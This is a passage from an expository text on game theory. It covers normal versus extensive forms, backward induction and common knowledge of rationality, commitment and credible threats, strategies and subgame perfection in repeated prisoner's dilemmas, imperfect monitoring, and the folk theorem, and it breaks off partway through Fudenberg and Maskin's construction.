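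Selten wrote in his later essay that von Neumann and Morgenstern were right, from their own standpoint, to think that the normal form contained everything essential. They asked what a player could guarantee, and a guarantee holds whether or not the opponent means to carry out their threats.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens defended the normal form on different grounds in 1986. They argued that a rational player can make every comparison in advance, so two trees with the same reduced normal form pose the same problem and should have the same solution. Their best support comes from F. B. Thompson and Norman Dalkey, who in the early 1950s identified a few small changes to a tree that seem irrelevant to a rational player, such as merging two successive decisions by the same person, adding a decision that has no effect, or reversing the order of two decisions when neither player sees the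 other's. Two trees have the same reduced normal form exactly when such changes can turn one into the other. Anyone who thinks the order of moves matters therefore has to say which of these changes would matter to a rational player.

We can turn the entry game into the game with sealed letters in two steps. First, we have the incumbent choose "tolerate" or "fight" without telling it whether the firm has entered. It chooses even if the firm stays out, when its choice has no effect. Second, since neither side now sees the other's choice, we can reverse the order or have them choose together. A follower of Selten should object to the first step, because the incumbent no longer knows that the firm has entered. Kohlberg and Mertens can reply that the incumbent's choice matters only if the firm has entered, so it should choose as if it knew this, and would then tolerate. The payoffs in the table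 support this reply, since "fight" is weakly dominated. It gives the incumbent 0 instead of 1 if the firm enters, and the same 2 if the firm stays out.

Theorists can use the table to find credible plans in other games too. In a *proper equilibrium*, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, players tremble but make mistakes that are more harmful to themselves much less often than less harmful ones. According to *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006), a proper equilibrium of a table leads to a sequential equilibrium in every tree that has this table. A theorist can therefore find plans that are credible in all of these trees without knowing the order of moves.

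Ignoring the tree can also change which outcome we predict. In one subgame perfect equilibrium of the concert game, Ann goes out and both players choose Bach. In another, she stays at home because both would choose Stravinsky if she went out. Kohlberg and Mertens looked for *hyperstable* sets of equilibria, which survive small changes in payoffs both in the original game and in every game with the same reduced normal form. Hyperstability is hard to check because we can create infinitely many such games by adding strategies that duplicate lotteries over the existing ones.

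Pahl and Pimienta (2025) proved in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that, in almost all two-player games, a connected group of equilibria is hyperstable if and only if its *index*, a whole number from topology, is not zero. An equilibrium in which anyone who deviates alone becomes strictly worse off has index 1, and the indices of all the groups in a game add up to 1. In the concert game, going out to Bach is an equilibrium of this kind. All the other equilibria belong to one group, in which Ann stays at home because Bob would choose Stravinsky with probability at least 1/3. That group must have index 0, so it is not hyperstable.

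The surviving equilibrium is the one that forward induction selects, though the argument includes no step about what Bob infers from Ann's departure. For ideal players, who lose nothing by deciding everything in advance, Kohlberg and Mertens seem to have the better case. But when people might slip or reconsider at each decision, splitting one decision into two gives them another opportunity to do so. Selten's separate agents represent that extra opportunity, and the reduced table does not.

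### Surprises and backward induction

The incumbent in the entry game decides last, so its best choice doesn't depend on whether the other firm is rational. The other player's rationality can matter in longer games. In the game with four dollars, by backward induction, Bob should take two dollars because Ann, being rational, would take three at her next turn. But Bob gets to choose only if Ann has left one dollar, and by the same reasoning, a rational Ann would have taken it. He might conclude that she tends to leave money, in which case it would make sense for him to leave the two dollars and wait for four. If Ann expects this, it is rational for her to leave the first dollar and then take three.

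The economist Ken Binmore raised this objection to backward induction in 1987. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden applied it in 1989 to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates undermines the other's belief that both will always defect. Philip Reny showed that in many games the players cannot keep a common belief in each other's rationality at every decision. Binmore later wrote that people generally accepted his claim that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it.

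Aumann nevertheless proved, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see every earlier move. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains his model step by step. The model has a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. Players know their own strategies, but each knows only that the true state belongs to a certain group of states.

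A player is rational at a decision if he does not know of another strategy that would give him more from there on. He is *substantively rational* if he is rational at all of his decisions, even those he will never reach. In the game with four dollars, a substantively rational Bob would take four dollars whatever he knew. If Ann knows this, she would take three. If Bob knows that she knows, he would take two, and if Ann knows that as well, she would take one.

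The theorem is correct, but it concerns what the players know at the start. If Ann left the first dollar, either she would not be rational or the players would not have common knowledge that she was. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, denies that this makes the argument self-defeating. He also shows how to avoid the issue in Rosenthal's centipede game, which is similar to the game with four dollars. To prove that the first player ends that game immediately, it is enough to assume common knowledge that players choose rationally at the decisions they actually reach. If the last decision that play could reach under this assumption were not the first decision of the game, the player who chose just before it would have known that play would go no further, and would have gained by ending the game a step earlier. Continuing would then have been irrational, so the last reachable decision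 must be the first one.

This weaker assumption is not enough in every game. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the following one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) works through:

| Decision | Who chooses | If that player stops | If that player continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Bob chooses next |
| 2 | Bob | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann chooses next |
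| 3 | Ann | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 3, Bob 3 |

By backward induction, both players always continue and get 3 each. Suppose instead that Ann plans to stop at once, though she would continue at the third decision, that Bob plans to stop at the second, and that each knows the other's strategy. Ann is right to stop, since Bob would otherwise stop and leave her with only 1. Bob is irrational by Aumann's definition, because he knows that if he continued, Ann would too, and he would get 3.

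Stalnaker replied that if Bob ever had to choose, he would have learned that he was wrong about Ann. He might decide that someone who has made one strange choice will make another, and expect her to stop at the third decision. Stopping first would then get him 1 instead of 0. That expectation is compatible with his initial belief that she would continue. Stalnaker compares it to beliefs about *Hamlet*. We may think that nobody would have written the play if Shakespeare hadn't, but if we learned that Shakespeare was not the author, we would conclude that someone else was. If we judge Bob by the beliefs he would have at his decision, both players can be rational, and have common knowledge that they are, and still miss the outcome that is best for both.

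Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* traces the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to two readings of "if the player were to reach this point". Aumann keeps what Bob knows about Ann's strategy fixed, while Stalnaker lets Bob revise it. Stalnaker's reading is closer to the situation Bob would be in, but it gives weaker predictions, since almost any response can be rational after a surprise. Stalnaker accepted this because he thought the players, not theorists, should decide whether to treat a surprise as an isolated mistake. Trembling-hand perfection makes that decision for them by assuming that surprises are independent mistakes, which give no information about the next decision.

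Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, find that common knowledge of rationality rules out little in many games. They instead start from an established way of playing and ask what conditions it must meet to avoid being self-defeating. We can then require it to be subgame perfect, but this is a standard for good conventions and does not follow from the players' rationality alone.

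Even players who trust each other's rationality may not have had time to work out the right response. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies games with clocks, as in chess, where a player's thinking time also gives the opponent time to prepare. In one example, a player can make a safe move worth 0 or an attack worth 1 if the opponent has no defence ready. She needs two units of time to prepare the attack, and he needs four to prepare the defence. He can use her thinking time plus one unit on his own clock. If she attacks after two units, he has only three, but if she thinks for a third, he has the four he needs. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, she thinks for exactly two units and attacks. Seven also distinguishes an optimal move from one that a player has verified. A player who has had time to examine only some of the opponent's replies can't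 be sure that an attack is sound, even if it is.

### Commitment

The incumbent in the entry game would do better if it could not change its mind. Suppose that before the firm decides, the incumbent installs a machine that starts a price war automatically if the firm enters. Nobody can switch the machine off, and the firm can see it. The firm now gets 0 if it stays out and −1 if it enters, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2. Without the machine, the firm enters and the incumbent gets 1.

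An incumbent that only plans to fight if the firm enters can ignore that plan after the firm enters. If it has built the same instruction into a machine, it has no decision left to make. Installing the machine is an action in a new and longer game, and it is part of the subgame perfect equilibrium of that game. This is why Battigalli and colleagues insist that the game tree must show any opportunity to program a machine. The firm must also see the machine before it decides whether to enter. If it can't, the two sides are again playing the game with sealed letters.

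In games of pure conflict, a player never gains by revealing a strategy first. The incumbent does gain by revealing its strategy, because both it and the firm want to avoid a price war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that most conflicts combine opposed and shared interests in this way, and that strategy in them is about exploiting potential force. Writing about nuclear deterrence, he observed that a threat has to be credible to work. A country can make its threat credible by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, staking its honour on a response, or giving the means of retaliation to those with the strongest resolve. For the same reason, having more options can be a disadvantage. A country that is ready to fight a limited war may weaken its threat of massive retaliation, because it has a less destructive option.

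Delegating the response to an agent commits the incumbent only if the incumbent can't call the agent off or the agent wants to fight. A manager who enjoys price wars may deter the entrant, but one who is only following orders will stop when the owner says to.

A player can also commit by changing its own payoffs. The incumbent could deposit 2 with a third party, who keeps the money only if the incumbent tolerates entry. Tolerating would then leave the incumbent with −1, so it would prefer to fight and get 0. If the firm stays out, the threat costs the incumbent nothing because it gets its deposit back.

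Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that a plaintiff who brings a meritless lawsuit in the hope of a settlement can make her threat to go to trial credible by paying her legal fees early. Suppose a trial would win her 5 on average but cost her 20 in fees. She would drop the case before trial, so the defendant can ignore her. If she pays the 20 in advance and can't get it back, she then gains 5 on average by going to trial. A defendant who would spend 40 on a defence and lose 5 on average should now be willing to pay up to 45 to settle. A settlement halfway between 5 and 45 would give her 25, which more than covers her fees.

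Commitment is risky because the machine will start a price war even when this no longer serves any purpose. If the firm enters by mistake with probability *ε*, the incumbent averages 2(1 − *ε*) with the machine, which is better than 1 only if *ε* is below 1/2. Schelling saw a similar danger in threats of all-out retaliation. An enemy who decides to ignore such a threat has good reason to begin with an all-out attack, since a smaller one would bring the same punishment. The threat also works only if the enemy believes complying will keep him safe. Otherwise he may strike first to avoid being disarmed.

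## What a strategy is in a repeated game

When two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, neither can respond to the other's choice, but if they play again, each can take the first round into account. In a *repeated game*, the same players play one game, the *stage game*, round after round. Under *perfect monitoring*, every player sees after each round what everyone did.

A history is a list of both players' actions in every round so far. For example, the history after two rounds might be that Ann and Bob both defected in the first, and Ann cooperated while Bob defected in the second. A strategy is a function *s* that assigns an action *s*(*h*) to every finite history *h*, including the empty history before the first round. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition applied to a game tree in which each player has exactly one information set for each history. Finite histories are enough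 even if the game never ends, because only finitely many rounds come before any decision.

The London School of Economics lecture notes *Repeated Games* call a choice in the stage game an action and use "strategy" only for behaviour in the repeated game. In an exercise in *Repeated Games*, from the documentation for the programming library Nashpy, students are expected to reject a plan because it specifies no action after one of the possible first rounds.

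### How many strategies there are

In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann's strategy specifies an action for the first round and a second-round action for each of the four possible first-round outcomes. With two actions available at each of these 5 histories, she has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. A third round adds 4 × 4 = 16 histories, for 21 in all, giving Ann 2 × 2⁴ × 2¹⁶ = 2²¹, or 2,097,152, strategies, as *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2015) calculates.

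Since there are 4ᵗ histories of *t* rounds, a strategy for *T* rounds needs

1 + 4 + … + 4ᵀ⁻¹ = (4ᵀ − 1)/3

instructions, and the number of strategies is 2 to that power.

Reduced strategies are much less numerous. Ann's own strategy determines what she does, so a reduced strategy needs instructions only for the different things Bob might do. He can act in 2ᵗ ways over *t* rounds, so she needs

1 + 2 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1

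instructions, and the number of reduced strategies is 2 to that power.

| Rounds | Histories | Strategies | Instructions in a reduced strategy | Reduced strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 32,768 |

In the three-round game, 14 of a strategy's 21 instructions are for histories that the strategy itself prevents. Each reduced strategy therefore stands for 2¹⁴ = 16,384 complete ones.

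The same reasoning works for other stage games. Suppose a player has *m* actions and the other players have *k* possible combinations of actions, with *k* at least 2. Each round then has *mk* possible results, so the player has *m* to the power ((*mk*)ᵀ − 1)/(*mk* − 1) strategies and *m* to the power (*kᵀ* − 1)/(*k* − 1) reduced strategies. For example, if a third person joins a two-round prisoner's dilemma, Ann has 9 histories to plan for, 512 strategies and 32 reduced strategies.

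### Three strategies and one path

Most of these functions have no short description, but a few do. Write C for cooperate and D for defect:

*Always cooperate*: *s*(*h*) = C for every *h*.

*Tit for tat* is the strategy *s* for which *s*(*h*) = C if *h* is empty or the other player's last action in *h* is C, and *s*(*h*) = D otherwise.

*Grim trigger*: *s*(*h*) = C if *h* contains no D by either player, and *s*(*h*) = D otherwise.

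Tit for tat is well known for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In the two-round game, the three strategies give Ann these instructions:

| What happened in round 1 | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | C | C | C |
| Ann C, Bob C | C | C | C |
| Ann C, Bob D | C | D | D |
| Ann D, Bob C | C | C | D |
| Ann D, Bob D | C | D | D |

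All three strategies begin with C and prescribe C after any history that contains only C, so if Ann and Bob each use one of them, they will cooperate in every round. All nine possible pairs of strategies therefore produce the same path, and someone who watched a thousand rounds could not tell which pair the players were using.

The players could find out each other's strategies by experimenting. Suppose Bob defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If Ann always cooperates, she will ignore the defection. If she plays tit for tat or grim trigger, she will defect in round 2. In round 3, she will cooperate again under tit for tat but keep defecting under grim trigger.

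These unseen differences affect whether a pair is an equilibrium. If Ann always cooperates, Bob can defect in every round and get 5 each time instead of 3. So no pair that includes "always cooperate" is a Nash equilibrium. Whether the other pairs are equilibria depends on how much the players care about later rounds.

### Payoffs over time

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later. A player who gets *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on values the whole stream at *u*₁ + δ*u*₂ + δ²*u*₃ + …. Multiplying this sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average, so that 3 in every round averages 3. A player who gets 5 once and 1 ever after averages

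(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ.

The discount factor δ can represent impatience or the chance that the game will end. Pommey, in *Game Theory*, combines an interest rate *r* with a probability *p* that the game ends after the current round, which gives δ = (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*). At 5% interest and a 10% chance of ending, δ is about 0.86. An infinitely repeated game can therefore represent a job or a business relationship that will eventually end, when nobody knows which round will be the last.

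A known last round changes the result. Suppose a Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma involved some cooperation, and take the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates there could gain by defecting from then on, and would lose nothing later because the other player was already going to defect in every later round. Every Nash equilibrium therefore leads to defection in every round. *Sequential Games* notes that many strategy profiles are equilibria, but they all produce this same path.

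With no known last round, we can't work backwards from the end. But what remains after any history is an exact copy of the original game. We can therefore define the *continuation* of a strategy *s* after a history *h* as the function

*s*|*h*(*h*′) = *s*(*hh*′),

where *hh*′ is the history *h* followed by *h*′. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, points out that this continuation is itself a strategy for the original game. The continuation of grim trigger, for example, is grim trigger again if nobody has defected, and "always defect" if somebody has. A profile is subgame perfect if, after every history, the players' continuations form a Nash equilibrium.

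### Testing grim trigger

Suppose both players use grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. Ann gets 3 in every round if she keeps cooperating. If she defects, she gets 5 once, and Bob then defects forever. Her best reply is to defect forever too, which gives her 1 in each later round and an average of 5 − 4δ. She does not gain by defecting if

3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting later doesn't change the comparison, because the game ahead of her is the same in each cooperative round. Both players using grim trigger is therefore a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2.

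To check subgame perfection, we must also consider the histories in which somebody has defected. Bob will defect in every later round, whatever Ann does. If she cooperates once, she gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later, so she should defect, as her strategy prescribes. The one-deviation principle applies because of discounting, so it is enough to check these histories and those in which nobody has defected. Grim trigger is therefore also subgame perfect when δ ≥ 1/2.

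The threshold depends on the payoffs. Defection gives Ann 2 more at once and 2 less in each later round. Pommey calculates that if the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 100 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98.

### Testing tit for tat

Tit for tat punishes a defection less severely, so it deters one only if the players are more patient. If Bob uses tit for tat and Ann defects once, she gets 5 instead of 3. She can restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round while Bob defects, which gives her 0 instead of 3. She gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so she doesn't benefit from defecting if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

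Ann could also defect for several rounds before making peace, or never make peace. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of lecture notes, checks the first possibility, which it says the accompanying textbook ignores. Defecting forever is unprofitable once δ is at least 1/2, and when δ is at least 2/3, each extra round of defection before peace lowers her total. Tit for tat against itself is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 2/3. The threshold is also 2/3 if one player uses tit for tat and the other grim trigger, because the player facing tit for tat is harder to deter.

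To test for subgame perfection, we need to check only four classes of history, because both players' continuations depend only on the last round. For each one, we compare Ann's average if she follows tit for tat with her average if she changes her next action and then goes back to it:

| Last round | Payoffs if Ann follows tit for tat | Payoffs if she changes one action | She does not gain if |
|---|---|---|---|
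| none, or both cooperated | 3, 3, 3, … (average 3) | 5, 0, 5, 0, … (average 5/(1 + δ)) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| only Bob defected | 5, 0, 5, 0, … (average 5/(1 + δ)) | 3, 3, 3, … (average 3) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| only Ann defected | 0, 5, 0, 5, … (average 5δ/(1 + δ)) | 1, 1, 1, … (average 1) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| both defected | 1, 1, 1, … (average 1) | 0, 5, 0, 5, … (average 5δ/(1 + δ)) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The first two conditions together require δ to be exactly 2/3, and the last two require it to be exactly 1/4, so tit for tat is never subgame perfect with these payoffs. If δ is above 2/3, players are patient enough for the threat of retaliation to deter defection, but also patient enough to prefer forgiving a defection to retaliating. If Ann retaliated, she and Bob would take turns defecting forever, whereas letting the defection pass would give her 3 in every round.

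Other payoffs can give a different answer. Let *T* be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, and *S* the payoff from cooperating against a defector. For all four comparisons to come out right, Ann must be indifferent in each of them, which gives two equations:

*T* + δ*S* = (1 + δ)*R* and *S* + δ*T* = (1 + δ)*P*.

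Adding them and dividing by 1 + δ gives *T* + *S* = *R* + *P*. With our payoffs, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4. The payoffs in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so both sides equal 3. Tit for tat is subgame perfect there, but only at δ = 1/2. Ali uses 4, 3, 1 and −1 and asks students to prove that tit for tat fails at every discount factor.

Ali's payoffs also show why we have to apply the one-deviation test after every history. A profile may fail to be a Nash equilibrium even if no single change on the path of play raises a player's payoff. Suppose δ is 0.3 and both players use tit for tat. If Ann defects once and then returns to tit for tat, her payoffs are 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on, which average about 2.85, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If she defects forever, however, she averages 3.1. The single change lowers her average only because tit for tat requires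 her to cooperate in the next round, when she would do better to defect again.

### Two versions of grim trigger

Under grim trigger as defined above, a player defects forever once anyone has defected, including the player themselves. In a second version, which fits Nash's description of the plan, a player defects forever only if the *other* player has defected. LSE calls the second version "grim trigger" and the first "modified grim trigger", while Pommey calls the first "grim trigger".

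The two versions differ only after histories in which the player has defected and the opponent never has. Such a history cannot occur under either version, because a player following either one cooperates for as long as the opponent does. The two are therefore the same reduced strategy, and each version, played against itself, is a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2.

Suppose both players use the opponent-only version and Ann defects by mistake in the first round while Bob cooperates. Bob has seen a defection, so he will defect forever. Ann has not seen one from him, so she cooperates in round 2. She would get 0 in that round and 1 in every round after it, for an average of δ. If she instead defected from round 2 on, she would average 1, which is more whatever the discount factor. The opponent-only version is therefore never subgame perfect. Under the other version, Ann defects after her own mistake,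 which is her best reply because Bob is about to defect.

Other strategies share this weakness with grim trigger. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy *reactive* if it depends only on the opponent's past actions. Tit for tat and the opponent-only grim trigger are both reactive. Kalai, Samet and Stanford prove that if one player's strategy is reactive and the pair of strategies remains subgame perfect over some range of the other player's discount factors, however narrow, both players must defect in every round.

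For the proof, suppose Bob's strategy is reactive, and compare two histories in which Ann's actions are the same but Bob's differ. His strategy does not depend on his own past actions, so its continuation is the same after both histories. Ann's continuation must be a best reply to it in both cases, so her total payoff must also be the same. If the two totals are equal across a range of discount factors, her payoffs must be equal in each round. Ann's payoff is different for each of the four results of a prisoner's dilemma, so the two paths must be identical. Bob's actions therefore cannot affect later rounds, and he should defect in every round. Ann's best reply is to do the same. Tit for tat is an exception only at isolated discount factors, where there is what Kalai and colleagues call an accidental match between payoffs and discounting.

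Their result shows why the extra instructions in a complete strategy matter. Every reduced strategy can be written in exactly one reactive form, because Ann's plan and Bob's actions together determine everything Ann has done. Reactive strategies are therefore enough to predict play between two given strategies. But for cooperation to be subgame perfect at more than a few isolated discount factors, a player's instructions must depend on that player's own past actions, even though the plan itself determines what those actions will be.

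### When players do not see what happened

So far, both players have known the whole history. But two firms in the same market may see only the price, which depends on how much each firm produces and on chance. Each firm's strategy then has to be a function of what that firm observes.

*Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013) defines a player's *private history* as the past public signals and the player's own past actions and payoffs. A strategy assigns an action to every private history. A *public strategy* uses only the public signals, so it assigns the same action to any two private histories that contain the same signals.

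Suppose each firm restricts its output until the price falls below some level, and then produces a large quantity forever. This is a version of grim trigger in which a low price takes the place of an observed defection. Both firms see the same price, so they switch in the same round, and each knows how the other will continue. Sometimes they will switch because bad luck lowered the price, even though neither has cheated.

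A firm that has secretly overproduced can ignore this when it chooses its next output, because the other firm responds only to the price. Under perfect monitoring, Ann had to take her own defection into account because Bob had seen it. In both cases, a player needs to know what the opponent will respond to.

Subgame perfection is little help here. Neither firm can tell exactly what the other has produced, so no new subgame begins after the first round. Game theorists instead look for *perfect public equilibria*, in which the players use public strategies whose continuations form a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of public signals.

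The problem is worse when each player gets a separate, private signal. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a report of what the other did, and each report is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both plan to cooperate until they receive a report of defection or defect themselves, and to defect forever after that. If both cooperate in the first round, there is a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) that exactly one report is wrong. The continuation for the player who receives it is then to always defect, while the other's is still to cooperate until a report of defection arrives, and neither knows that the two plans no longer match.

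*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) treats a player's future payoff as a function of all players' private histories. Each player knows only their own history, so they have to average over what the others may have seen.

This uncertainty makes it hard to punish anyone. Suppose Ann receives a report that Bob defected in the first round. If she believes he is following the plan, she must conclude that he cooperated and the report is wrong. Her report also gives her no information about his, so she still thinks there is a 95% chance that he received a good report. She would believe the same after a good report of her own, so she faces the same decision either way. But her strategy is to cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one. Both actions can be optimal only if she is indifferent between them.

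*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) rules out such coincidences by requiring a strategy profile to be an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. Grim trigger meets this standard under perfect monitoring because it is an equilibrium at every δ from 1/2 upwards. When private signals are independent in the way Ann's and Bob's reports are, defection in every round is the only behaviour that meets the standard in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

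Players can recover a shared history by talking. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023), players make public announcements in each round, for example about the signals they have just received. A strategy then consists of a rule for acting and a rule for choosing what to announce. Both rules can depend on past announcements, which everyone has heard, instead of on players' private histories from earlier rounds.

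## How punishments that are never carried out sustain cooperation

When Ann and Bob both use grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each has reason to cooperate only because the other's plan includes a punishment for defecting, which neither ever has to carry out.

The *folk theorem* extends this idea to almost any repeated game. Roughly, patient players can sustain any pattern of play in equilibrium if it gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player to. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. To prove it, we specify how players would respond to deviations that never happen in equilibrium.

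### The theorem and its proof

A list of average payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the stage game's results. In the prisoner's dilemma, those results are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). For example, if Ann and Bob are patient and take turns defecting while the other cooperates, they average about 2.5 each. They can also use a public lottery before each round to decide which result to aim for.

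A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. If *g* is the player's payoff in the stage game, it equals

min over the others' actions of max over the player's own actions of *g*.

The lowest payoff the other player can hold Ann to in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, because her best reply to defection is to defect. In some games the others have to randomize to hold a player to the minimum, as Bob did to hold Ann to −1/8 in the hidden-coin game.

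No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, since the player could always switch to the best reply in each round. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) call this obvious in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*. Surprisingly, an equilibrium requires little else. In the Nash equilibrium version of the folk theorem, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minmax are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough.

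Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove this by giving the players the following plan:

1. Play the actions that produce the target payoffs for as long as everyone has done so.
2. If one player departs from them, hold that player to the minmax payoff forever.
3. If several players depart at the same time, ignore it.

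The third instruction does no harm because a Nash equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone. Suppose a player gets *v* in every round under the plan, could get at most *b* in any single round, and has a minmax payoff of *m*. Deviating yields at most *b* once and *m* ever after, so the player does not gain if

*v* ≥ (1 − δ)*b* + δ*m*, that is, δ ≥ (*b* − *v*)/(*b* − *m*).

Because *v* is greater than *m*, the fraction is less than 1, so players who are patient enough will keep to the plan. For mutual cooperation, the fraction is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

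The threat of punishment can sustain a pattern of play that is much less fair than mutual cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ann defects while Bob cooperates. If they are patient, she averages about 4 and he averages about 1.5. Suppose also that any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Bob is most tempted to defect in odd rounds, when he would average 5 − 4δ by defecting and 3/(1 + δ) by carrying on. He therefore keeps to the pattern as long as δ is at least about 0.84.

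### Punishing for a limited time

Permanent punishment is often more than the players need. Suppose Ann and Bob respond to a defection by both defecting for *N* rounds, whatever happens in those rounds, and then cooperate again. A player who defects gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next *N* rounds, so defection doesn't pay if

δ + δ² + … + δᴺ ≥ 1.

| Rounds of punishment | Smallest δ that deters defection |
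|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.509 |
| forever | 0.5 |

One round of punishment never deters a player who discounts future payoffs at all, because the player gains 2 now and loses 2 later. With two rounds, the condition for deterrence is δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Extending the punishment beyond four or five rounds deters hardly anyone else.

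Players lose much less from a mistake when the punishment is short. If δ is 0.9 and someone defects by accident, two rounds of punishment leave the players with an average payoff of 2.62 from then on, compared with 1 under grim trigger.

### Making punishments credible

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can punish each other by playing the equilibrium of the stage game, so nobody wants to back out of the punishment. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the same punishment in other games. After a deviation, the players switch to a stage-game equilibrium forever. If they are patient enough, this sustains any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. As Fudenberg and Maskin point out, Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium, but these plans are also subgame perfect.

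Friedman's punishment, playing the stage-game equilibrium, may be mild. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 2 minus their total output. Together they can earn at most 1 per round. In the stage-game equilibrium each produces 2/3 and earns 4/9, so Friedman's punishment can support a division of the maximum profit only if each firm gets more than 4/9. But either firm could hold the other to its minmax payoff of 0 by producing 2, which drives the price to zero.

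The trouble with harsher punishments is that they can hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin study a game with these payoffs, in which the actions might be called "peace" and "attack":

| | Bob: peace | Bob: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: peace | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Ann: attack | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Bob can hold Ann to her minmax payoff of 0 by attacking, but he loses 2 per round if she stays peaceful. His threat to attack forever can be part of a Nash equilibrium, even though he wouldn't want to carry it out.

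Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1979, solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. The players punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain, then return to the original path. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target, as does anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Each punishment may have to be longer than the one before. This works without discounting because the players can make a punishment as severe as they like by prolonging it. With discounting, the distant rounds of a long punishment hardly matter. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, for some target payoffs in the peace-and-attack game, each further level of punishment requires a higher discount factor δ. The required values approach 1, so no δ below 1 satisfies them all.

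Their solution for two players is for both to punish at once. Suppose Ann and Bob want to average 1/2 each, and do so by drawing a public lottery in every round and both attacking with probability 1/4. After any departure, both attack for one round and then go back to the lottery. If someone departs during the punishment, they repeat it. A player who is supposed to attack can do so and get −1 now and 1/2 on average afterwards, for an overall average of

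−(1 − δ) + δ/2 = 1.5δ − 1.

A player who chooses peace instead gets 0 now but only postpones the punishment, since they must attack in the next round, which gives an average of δ(1.5δ − 1). Attacking now is at least as good when 1.5δ − 1 is not negative, so the plan is subgame perfect if δ is at least 2/3. The same method, with longer punishments where necessary, works for any feasible payoffs above the minmax in any two-player game, provided the players are patient enough.

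It can fail with three players. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three people each choose one of two options. All of them get 1 if their choices match, and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4. Whatever lotteries the players use, at least two of them lean towards the same option or are evenly split. The third can choose that option and get at least 1/4 in this round. If *w* is the lowest average that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can give, then

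*w* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*w*,

and so *w* ≥ 1/4. Since all three always receive the same payoff, they cannot punish one person without punishing everyone, or reward those who carried out the punishment.

Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition on the *dimension* of the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax. With *n* players it must be *n*-dimensional, which means that the players can raise or lower each person's average payoff separately. In the matching game, the set is only a line. When the condition holds, the plan has three phases:

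1. *Target*: play the actions that give the target payoffs. If a player deviates, move to the punishment phase against that player.
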